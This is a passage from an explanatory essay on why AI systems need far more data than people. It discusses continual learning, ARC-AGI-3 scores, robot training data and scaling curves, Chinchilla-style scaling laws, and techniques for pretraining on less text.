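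The obvious method is to update the model's parameters after each day's work, but this can damage older skills because the same parameters serve many purposes. For example, training on one Atari game interfered with another. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training material with the new, but doing so every day is slow and expensive. The day's work would also need to be graded. If the only feedback is that one customer complained, the update is based on less than one bit of information.

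Most current systems store lessons as text instead of changing their parameters. One method is compaction, in which a model summarizes the older part of its context before it runs out of room. Another is to keep the model's private reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning both on for GPT-5.6, with no new training. According to The Decoder, the model had been scoring 7.8% because the official test software discarded its reasoning after every action.

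A model can also keep notes in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system built around an open model that learns the rules of a game through short experiments. It writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and small programs it can reuse. These files remain when the context fills up and the model has to start a fresh one. Another team, led by Alexis Fox, gives the model a record of everything it has seen and done, which it can search with code.

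Notes work well for facts, such as which colleague approves refunds. They are probably less suited to skills that improve gradually with practice, just as reading notes won't make someone a fluent typist. A year's worth of notes also takes a long time to read, and the model has to find the relevant ones.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize, uses simple video games to test how quickly people and models learn something new. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people take on their first try, so it measures sample efficiency directly. A score of 100% means the model completed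 every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the players who finished it. The players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not choose for their skill at puzzles. An earlier version used the second-best player's number of actions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed this because one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score under the earlier baseline.

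In March 2026 the best model scored about 0.5%. The table gives the latest scores for three leading models. The first column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. The second comes from Faisal and gives scores with ARC Prize's standard software. With that software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

| Model | Highest listed score | Score with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
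| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The OpenAI and Google models get their highest scores with software that also preserves their reasoning between moves. Each model has the same parameters in both columns, so what it retains during a game greatly affects how well it plays.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored up to 99.9%, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the platform game that Dubey and colleagues used in 2018, a reinforcement learning program needed more than a thousand times as many actions as people did. The change is far too large for differences between the games to explain.

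Pretraining helped GPT-6 Astra a lot, much as childhood helps an adult player. Developers could also have trained their models on the public games or similar ones, which would have given the models a prior for this kind of puzzle. But the models still had to work out the rules of the hidden games for themselves. Their skill extended to games they hadn't practised, which is evidence against a strong version of Ord's prediction. It also shows that a model can need billions of examples in training and then learn a new task from less experience than a person needs.

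The score doesn't count how much computing a model does between moves, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. The games wait for the player, their rules never change, and every level has a definite solution. ARC Prize says a full score therefore doesn't show that a model has reached human-level general intelligence. The foundation plans to release a new test in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

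## How do robots get physical experience, and how much do they have?

Software can play thousands of games at once, but a robot learning to fold towels needs recordings of real towels being folded, or a very good simulation. Until recently, hardly anyone had made such recordings. In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the shortage as a gap of 100,000 years.

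### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data. Many people and robots working in parallel had produced it in less than a year, so at that pace it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT.

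Goldberg took the figure from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of the company Physical Intelligence, and we can check it roughly for text. Someone who read 238 words a minute and never stopped would get through

238 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 125 million words a year.

Over 100,000 years, that comes to 12.5 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, which is close to what the Abu Dhabi team used for its largest model. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg gave the same figure for text alone and said robots would probably need even more, because he thinks physical skill is more complex than language.

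Goldberg's 100,000-year gap is between robots and language models, not between robots and people, who need far less practice to learn a task such as folding a towel. His forecast also assumes that data collection never speeds up, but it soon did. In November 2025, the company Generalist was already gathering more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, the equivalent of over a year of continuous recording, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. At that rate, one company would fill the gap in about 1,700 years, which is a sixtieth of Goldberg's figure but still far too long to wait.

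### Where the recordings come from

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The recording shows the robot which movements to make when the scene looks a certain way. But eight hours of work gives at most eight hours of data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of even a low-cost station with two arms at about $20,000. It also reports that 50 people worked over twelve months to produce the 350 hours in DROID, one of the best-known collections, an average of seven hours each. Operators also move the arms slowly and often pause. Ma and colleagues found about 8,000 separate movement sequences in 100 hours of robot recordings, compared with 45,000 in 100 hours of people using their own hands.

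A cheaper method uses a handheld gripper instead of a whole robot. A worker can take the gripper into any kitchen or workshop and pick things up with it, while the device records how it moves and when it closes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. A second AI model described what changed in each clip, labelling the whole collection in about two weeks. Because a robot's arm doesn't bend or reach like a person's, Xiaomi trained its model further on about 10,000 hours of other material, including 7,200 hours from its own robots.

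People can also wear a head-mounted camera while they work, without the gripper. This egocentric video costs the least, and one collection, Egocentric-100K, contains 100,000 hours from 14,228 factory workers. But the video contains no motor commands, so software has to estimate where each wrist was and how far the hand was open, then translate this into the position of a gripper. Goldberg didn't expect anyone to extract precise finger movements from ordinary internet video in the foreseeable future.

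Rough estimates of hand movement are still useful. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video, including about 41,000 hours from the internet with estimated wrist positions. In one experiment, they trained one model on 1,000 hours of video alone and another on the same video with hand movements supplied for half of it. After both had further training on a simulated robot, the model trained on video alone succeeded on 13% of attempts in scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, and the other succeeded on 35%.

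Simulation can provide more experience, since developers can run as many virtual robots as they can afford. It works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of the surfaces, which are hard to measure and model. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

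Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already have jobs. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. In four years they sorted over 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data. Driverless taxis supply data to their owners in the same way. The recordings are accurate, and customers pay for the work that produces them. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can learn on the job, and sorting parcels won't teach it to cook. Goldberg suggests starting with narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning isn't yet reliable, and moving into related jobs as the data grows.

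### More hours than a childhood

At sixteen waking hours a day, a person is awake for 5,840 hours a year. The table converts some of the main collections into years of waking life.

| Collection | How people recorded it | Hours | Waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Teleoperation | 350 | 3 weeks |
| AgiBot World | Teleoperation, 100 robots | 2,976 | 6 months |
| Open-HumanWAM | Head cameras | 50,000 | 9 years |
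| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 17 years |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | Wearable devices | 500,000 | 86 years |
| DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | Head cameras | 1,000,000 | 171 years |

Xiaomi's collection is about as long as one childhood, and the largest collection is as long as eight or nine childhoods. These collections also contain more practice per hour than a child gets. Children spend much of the day eating, listening or looking out of the window, whereas Ma and colleagues discarded more than half of their original 104,000 hours, mostly because no hands were in view or little was happening.

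The robots at the bottom of the table have more hours of experience than any twenty-year-old but are no better with their hands, so the number of hours alone can't explain human skill. The robots probably learn less from each hour, and an hour of recordings probably offers less to learn from than an hour of life. The recordings come from thousands of other people's bodies, and the robot, like the carried kittens, can't choose what it sees.

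### Human video against robot data

An hour of robot data might be worth many hours of human video, since it comes from the right kind of body. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues tested this by pretraining the same network on 5,000 hours of either robot data or human video. They then trained both versions on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 robot tasks and measured how well each predicted a robot's movements in recordings it hadn't seen.

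On the 15 practised tasks, the error was similar after training on human video (0.0067) and on robot data (0.0071). On 25 new tasks, the error was 20% lower after human video (0.0204, against 0.0254 after robot data). More robot data hardly helped with the new tasks, as the error stayed near 0.025 whether the network was trained on 100 hours or 5,000.

Predicting movements more accurately doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the job, and the team didn't compare the two versions on a real robot. It did test a real robot with pretraining on human video and with no pretraining of this kind. When the objects were unfamiliar, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials with the pretraining and in none without it. *Open-HumanWAM*, a later study by much of the same team, compared human video with robot data in simulation. With 5,000 hours of data each, the version trained on human video completed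 52% of attempts in scenes with new backgrounds, and the version trained on robot data completed 46%.

The most likely reason is variety. Robots mostly record in a few laboratories, while people wearing head cameras record wherever they go. Ma and colleagues also compared collections of the same length that covered different numbers of tasks and scenes. The robot succeeded more often after training on 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks than on 100 hours covering 62. Toddlers learning to walk get similarly varied practice.

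### What ten more points would cost

*Open-HumanWAM* also offers the clearest measurement of what additional hours are worth. Ma and colleagues pretrained copies of a model on between 100 and 10,000 hours of human video, gave each copy 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and counted how often it succeeded. The results fell close to a line of the form

success rate = a + b log₁₀ H,

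where H is the number of hours of video and b is the gain from ten times as many. In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success rose from 71.2% at 100 hours to 80.0% at 10,000, and the fitted b was 4.43 points.

Suppose we want ten more points, to reach 90%, and the trend holds. The collection would have to grow by a factor of

10^(10 / 4.43) ≈ 181,

from 10,000 hours to 1.8 million. That is about 310 years of waking life, or fifteen childhoods. Going all the way to 100% would take some 330 million hours, more than a third of Goldberg's 100,000 years. For this design, then, a gap on his scale really would exist.

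In the same study, the outlook was much better for scenes with new backgrounds and tabletops. Success rose from 25.2% to 58.1%, with a fitted gain of 15.88 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human video. At that rate, ten more points would take about 43,000 hours, which the team already has. Human video seems to help a robot cope with changed surroundings more than it improves the robot's technique on a task it has practised.

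The second result came from a new design, in which the model first generates a short video of what should happen next and then chooses movements to match it. The new design also describes positions differently. It scored 87.9% in familiar scenes with no human video, while the original design would have needed around 600,000 hours of it to match that. Adding up to 50,000 hours of human video made almost no difference in familiar scenes, but it raised success from 29% to 73% with new backgrounds.

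Pretraining also reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs for each new task because, like the teenager learning to drive, the robot has already done most of its learning. In tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than one without pretraining did after fifty.

Other groups have found the same general pattern with different robots and measures. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of hours, up to 20,854 hours of human video. Xiaomi tried its model on four jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms it had never seen. It succeeded 26% of the time without pretraining on movements, 53% after about 2,500 hours and 75% after about 20,000. The last doubling added six points. (Xiaomi ran this test on only a fifth of its collection,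 so nobody has measured what the other 80,000 hours would add.)

Generalist fitted a power law to its GEN-0 models, which had up to 270,000 hours to learn from:

L = (D_c / D)^α.

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement on a given job, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the job. Under this law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. The law held only for large enough networks: those with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

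A steady rise in a model's average score can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. After some further training on robots, the model's average score on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. But its success rate at turning a key in a lockbox was zero at the first three sizes and 90% at the last. No one could have predicted from the first three results whether another tenfold increase would help.

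### What a camera can't record

People rely on touch to thread a needle or feel for a light switch, and video doesn't record it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised this objection to training robots on video in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that engineers have spent decades learning to record sound and pictures but have no comparable way to record touch. He concluded that robots would not become dexterous by watching people.

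*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by training networks to predict video of people at work, using up to 30,000 hours from 14,000 people. Each network received one frame and the movements the person was about to make, and generated the next 1.6 seconds. The researchers then used software to outline the hands and objects in the real and predicted videos, and measured how much the outlines overlapped, with 1 for a perfect match. Because the software makes mistakes, the highest realistic scores were 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

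With more data, the predicted hands soon came close to the real ones, but the predicted objects did not. In one example, the hands are in almost exactly the right place, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape. The fitted curves level off at about 0.80 for hands and 0.57 for objects, and by 30,000 hours the networks had reached 93% of the limit for objects. Making the network four times larger raised that limit by only 0.034. At that rate, a network would have to be thousands of times larger to predict objects as well as hands.

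Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons. How an object responds to a push depends on its weight, stiffness and friction, which a single picture doesn't fully reveal. The fingers also hide the most important place, where they touch the object. Changing the training so that the network could no longer rely on copying how the objects looked a moment before raised the objects' score from 0.527 to 0.546. This suggests that the training method is part of the problem, but most of the gap remained.

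This is good evidence that watching alone teaches less about objects than about hands, but weaker evidence for Brooks's claim that robots can't become dexterous. A working robot gets new images many times a second, so it can notice that the paper has slipped and correct its grip, even if it couldn't have predicted the slip. DYNA-2 learned to turn a key, which depends heavily on contact, after pretraining on video without touch data. Researchers have also begun to add touch to the data. Ma and colleagues mention one model, Being-H0.8, that learns to predict both camera images and touch sensor readings.

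### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots have become reliable at some short, repetitive jobs. In April 2026 Generalist introduced GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of data from wearable devices and no robot data. After about one hour of robot data for each job, it succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. The earlier GEN-0 averaged 64% on these jobs, and the same kind of model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help and packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. With a 99% success rate, the chance of packing blocks 1,800 times in a row would be one in 70 million, so the true rate on that job must be far higher.

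Whether a 99% success rate is enough depends on the job. GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. Working non-stop, it would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three, which a packing hall might accept. Generalist says GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some tasks, and that some tasks need a higher rate to be useful.

By August robots could also learn a simple skill from a single demonstration. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, including opening a jar, undoing a zip and taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time, with no change to its parameters. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Learning from a single demonstration is the physical counterpart of in-context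 learning in language models, and Generalist had not trained the robot to do it.

GEN-1.5 can also improvise. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana in the same way. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, although no one had shown it how and Generalist knows of nothing similar in the model's pretraining data. A six-year-old could do this easily, but factory robots have always lacked this kind of adaptability.

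Longer jobs in unfamiliar places are still difficult. Even small error rates add up over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 83% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete ten steps in a row only 16% of the time. In a simulated test with thousands of different kitchens, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of single actions, 57% of longer tasks it had practised, and 32% of longer tasks it had not practised. On RoboDojo, another simulated test, it completed 24% of jobs with many steps and 4% of jobs with open-ended instructions. Ma and colleagues report that stronger systems have since appeared on that test.

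Results on real robots are similar. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a robot on 20 tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, showing it only a picture of the desired result. Pretraining on 14,600 hours of robot data produced a success rate of 20%, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised it to 30.5%. Even with the added video, the robot was much less capable than a twenty-year-old who can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

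### Is data still the limit?

Generalist announced in 2025 that "Robotics is no longer limited by data", and its later results are the best argument for optimism. People can record useful experience without a robot, so the supply can grow as fast as companies can hand out recording devices, and more of it improves performance on every task they have measured. The robot data needed for each new job has shrunk from hundreds of hours for the best GEN-0 results to one hour for GEN-1 and a few minutes for GEN-1.5, though the GEN-1.5 tasks were simpler. Dyna Robotics is planning for ten million hours of data.

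Goldberg agrees that general-purpose robots will come and that data will eventually contribute more than hand-built engineering, but he disagrees about when. In a September 2025 interview, he said that humanoid robots would not be working as surgeons or butlers within ten years, and that plumbers' and electricians' jobs were safe for a long time. He also said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb.

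Later developments have weakened part of his case. He thought usable data would come mainly from robots, but within a year companies were training on hundreds of thousands of hours recorded without robots. A machine that opens jars and undoes zips after one demonstration is also more dexterous than his examples would suggest. But his point about contact is still valid, because simulators model contact poorly and Dong and colleagues found that extra video helps least with it.

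The optimists' curves also have a weakness, since each step along them is a tenfold increase in hours of data. Going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 takes a few thousand people with cameras about a week. Two more steps, to ten million, would take them about two years, and the step after that nearly twenty. If companies can't recruit enough people to keep up, further progress will have to come from learning more from each hour, as it did when Ma and colleagues changed their design.

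## Could better learning algorithms close the gap?

Today's language models are trained on 57,000 to a million times as many words as a person reads by adulthood. Developers can keep collecting text and video, or find ways for models to learn more from existing data. The simplest change is to build a larger network, which generally needs less data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a model twenty times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

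### How much data a bigger model would save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A simple formula fitted the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of the team's models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too few tokens.

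The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1% larger must therefore use 1% less text. This cuts the size error by about α per cent and raises the data error by about β per cent. The best split of the budget, which researchers call compute-optimal, is the point where the two changes cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

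At that point, the size error is β/α times the data error. An infinitely large network would have no size error, so its data error could be 1 + β/α times as large without making it any worse overall. Because the data error is proportional to 1/D^β, the network could manage with less text by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β give an 8.5-fold saving. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a 7.1-fold saving.

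In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes the same calculation and rounds the answer to ten. Even an infinitely large model would then need thousands of times as many words as a person, so he concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Under the corrected formula, if a brain-sized network with 100 trillion parameters read the 200 million words a person meets by adulthood, it would predict text only about as well as a model smaller than the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, with 74 million parameters and 1.9 billion tokens of training text.

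### What the formula can't show

The saving of seven to nine times applies only to models that start with the compute-optimal balance of model size and training text. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion tokens with about 175 times less text. This supports Knoche's point that Tesla may need some of its data only because the network has to fit in a car.

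The formula is also least reliable for models with very little training text for their size, which is the case we need it for. A brain-sized network trained on the words a person encounters would have about 370,000 parameters per token. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula already fitted badly for the five models with the most parameters per token, which had more than 2.5. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one large set of training runs, this version's error when extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the standard formula's, though it did little better at the farthest points.

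A deeper problem is that the formula compares learners with the same prediction error. People are poor at predicting the next token, and Knoche says language models had already overtaken them by 2022. No person has reached a modern model's error after reading 200 million words, so we can't place people on this curve. Patel's million-fold gap is between learners that are good at different things. A gap remains when we measure skills instead, since models trained on as many words as a child hears do badly on unusual sentences and everyday physics, but its size could be very different.

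### Getting more from the same text

The formula also assumes that a model trains on each text only once. Repeating text is the easiest way to save data, and *q0* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes. After that, the model increasingly memorises its training text and eventually gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for ways around this limit in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They did not restrict computing power, but they gave their models only 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to what a person encounters while growing up.

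Their first remedy was weight decay, which continually pulls every parameter towards zero, so a pattern has to recur in the text to have a lasting effect. Large networks did best with about thirty times the usual amount. Error then kept falling as networks grew, where previously it had started to rise. The part of the error above a fixed floor fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, compared with 1/N^0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' results. The benefit of size therefore depends on how developers train the network.

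The other remedy was to train several networks on the same text from different random starting points and combine their predictions. Each network tends to learn different patterns, so the combined predictions contain fewer mistakes. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) takes this further by training ten networks of 1.8 billion parameters each on only 100 million tokens.

Developers can also use a model to produce new text from existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote each document up to 32 times, or inserted passages explaining how one part leads to the next. The table shows how much more text the comparison method would need to do equally well.

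| Method | Saving in text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything four times | Nearly 4 times | Reading it once |
| One large network with strong weight decay | 2.1 times | The best ordinary training, with repeats |
| Five such networks combined | 3.75 times | The best ordinary training, with repeats |
| Ten networks combined (Q Labs) | 10 times | A standard model |
| Rewritten or expanded documents | 1.5 to 1.8 times | Repeated text with strong weight decay |

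The figure for rewriting likely overstates the gain, because Llama 3.1, the model that did the rewriting, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Some of what it learned from them could have passed into the new text, although the researchers argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Knoche describes, mostly avoids this problem. A program finds pairs of related documents in the training collection, and a model learns to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents from the whole collection, and developers mix these into the training text. On question-answering tests, this gave up to 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much original text would have given. If such scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, a 60% share equals the improvement from about six times as much text.

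Another of Knoche's examples has held up less well. A model first trains on cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change from step to step under a hidden rule. The grids have no meaning, but predicting them requires the model to work out the rule, which might prepare it to find patterns in language. An earlier study reported faster learning and about 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of that gain, then eliminated it by choosing better starting values for the parameters. When they gave every method the same amount of computing, training on the grids never beat training on ordinary text.

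The grids did help a little when added to 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not when added to a billion. So they could help a model that gets as little text as a child does, but not one trained on trillions of words.

The largest multiple comes from specialised training. In their 2025 study, Kim and colleagues took a model that had finished its general training and taught it more mathematics. Eight combined networks, each trained on 4 billion tokens, scored slightly higher than one trained in the usual way on 73 billion, a 17.5-fold saving by the researchers' count. But about half of the improvement over the usual training on 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated text, before they combined any networks. The model trained on 73 billion tokens might also have done better with improved settings.

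All of this takes a lot of computing. The five combined networks have 7 billion parameters, about 700 times as many as the usual rule gives for 200 million tokens, and each network reads the text many times. The computing is needed mainly for training, since the team could compress eight networks into one and keep 83% of the benefit.

A tenfold reduction in training text is also small compared with a 57,000-fold gap. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that, whichever method they used, the avoidable error fell in proportion to about 1/D^0.235, where D is the number of training tokens. On that curve, their best estimated reduction in text, 5.17-fold with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, corresponds to cutting the avoidable error by about a third. A 57,000-fold reduction would require cutting the error to a thirteenth of its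 original level.

### Practising in an imagined world

The savings are larger in games, where a program can learn to predict how the world responds and then practise using those predictions. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned to play the building game *Minecraft* from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It first learned a world model that predicted the next images from the player's actions, then practised inside that model with reinforcement learning. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a row, without practising in the real game. It did much better than earlier programs that had used a hundred times as much data.

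Most of the recordings didn't need to include the player's key presses. With key presses for only 100 hours of play, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict their effects. But people had made all the recordings, so the program didn't have to discover that diamonds exist or where to dig.

EfficientZero V2 learns from its own play. It imagines the results of a few possible actions, spends most of its effort on the promising ones, and later goes back over old games with its improved world model. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, it gets about two hours of play on each. Researchers score each game as

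(program's score − random player's score) ÷ (human score − random player's score),

so 1 means human level. EfficientZero V2 averages 2.43, with a median of 1.29. An earlier version had already come close to the scores of DQN, a well-known program from 2015, with 500 times less play.

EfficientZero V2's results vary widely around the average, and it beats the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. It scores 62,000 on *Asterix*, where people score 8,500, but about 100 on *Private Eye*, where people score nearly 70,000. The games it does badly on tend to have rare rewards or large areas to explore. People may do better at these partly because they already know what a clue or a locked door is for.

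Byrnes doesn't think such programs tell us much about human efficiency. A person replaying a chess game in their head isn't paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes the place of new experience. A program can rehearse millions of times between one real game and the next, which he considers useful engineering but a poor explanation of how people learn so quickly. This is a fair objection to treating the brain as a version of EfficientZero, but it doesn't make the method less useful for closing the gap, because a machine doesn't have to learn from little data in the same way a person does.

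A language model could use the same approach for work in which results are slow or expensive to get. It could practise with a learned model of customers, for example, instead of waiting for real ones to react. Developers already do this in narrow cases, with one language model playing the user while another learns to help. They have had little reason to do it for programming, since running the code takes fewer resources than predicting the result. Nobody has yet built a world model general enough for an ordinary job, and a language model trained with an inaccurate one would learn the wrong lessons, as robots do when simulated friction is inaccurate.

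### Three explanations of the gap

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that this algorithm needs surprisingly little computing. He guesses that a machine with human-level ability could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. He bases this mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and partly on how little data people need. He thinks the brain differs too much from a language model to be seen as an enormous one, though he accepts that someone could coherently hold that view. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

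Knoche believes that developers know roughly which parts are missing: world models, practice on remembered experience, synthetic data and continual learning. Most of these reduce the data needed by using more computation. He expects that training a machine as capable as a person will take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card. He also doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections. The brain's rule has to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours, and the brain-like rules that researchers have tried don't outperform the standard ones on computer chips.

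Patel credits recent progress mainly to data and sees little sign that models have become more efficient at learning. The published methods show progress, but a small experiment that needs only a tenth of the data doesn't contradict him if the leading models are still trained on more text every year.

Developers may not have needed to use less text. While new text was plentiful, training on more of it usually took less computing than training ten networks on the same pages. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. If Knoche is right, sample efficiency should improve noticeably once the supply of text becomes the main constraint. If it doesn't, the case for a missing algorithm will be stronger.

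### The computing in a human lifetime

We can check these explanations against an estimate of how much computing a person does while learning. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years, that makes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Twenty years would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. The brain's speed is very uncertain, so the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

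AI developers already use this much computing. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matches DeepSeek's larger V4 model with about half the computing used to train GPT-3 and a fiftieth of that used to train DeepSeek's model. This puts DeepSeek's total at around 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or several human lifetimes' worth. A lack of total computing therefore can't explain why models need so much more text than people.

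Per word, however, the brain does around ten thousand times as much computing as DeepSeek. Over twenty years and 200 million words, a person's brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per word, while DeepSeek used about 3 × 10¹¹. Most of the brain's computing goes to seeing, moving and everything else a person does, but the difference fits Knoche's view that a learner can make up for a shortage of data with more computing.

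The estimate is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's single graphics card. A gaming card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations would take one card about 300 years and a thousand cards about four months. Byrnes could still be right if the brain does much less useful computing than Cotra assumed, or if an algorithm designed for chips could do the same job with fewer operations. Magic's result shows that large savings in computing are possible, but it doesn't show that Magic's model needed less text.

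### A sudden improvement in 2026

The newest evidence is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the prediction error of OpenAI's models at the end of pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this error on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in model size and training text should bring a smaller improvement than the last, so a steeper fall means either that OpenAI expanded its training very quickly or that its methods improved.

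Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against the amount of computing, which would help separate the effect of research from that of computing. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the two arrived together. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it succeeded, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing at once. On this account, the jump is a delayed improvement, and the pace should slow again.

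The measurements have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI's models have split text into tokens in different ways. The error also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives a similar curve for Anthropic's models and notes that it leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. None of these figures show how much text the models were trained on, so we can't use them to determine whether sample efficiency improved.

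Patel says developers hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This is more plausible than it sounds, because prediction error on a fixed text is a verifiable reward. An AI system can try a new training method on a small model and find out within hours whether it worked, and AI does best on this kind of task. In an early example, a system at Zhejiang University designed the leading model in the BabyLM competition's smallest category. But such a system might find methods that, like the cellular automata, work only in small experiments.

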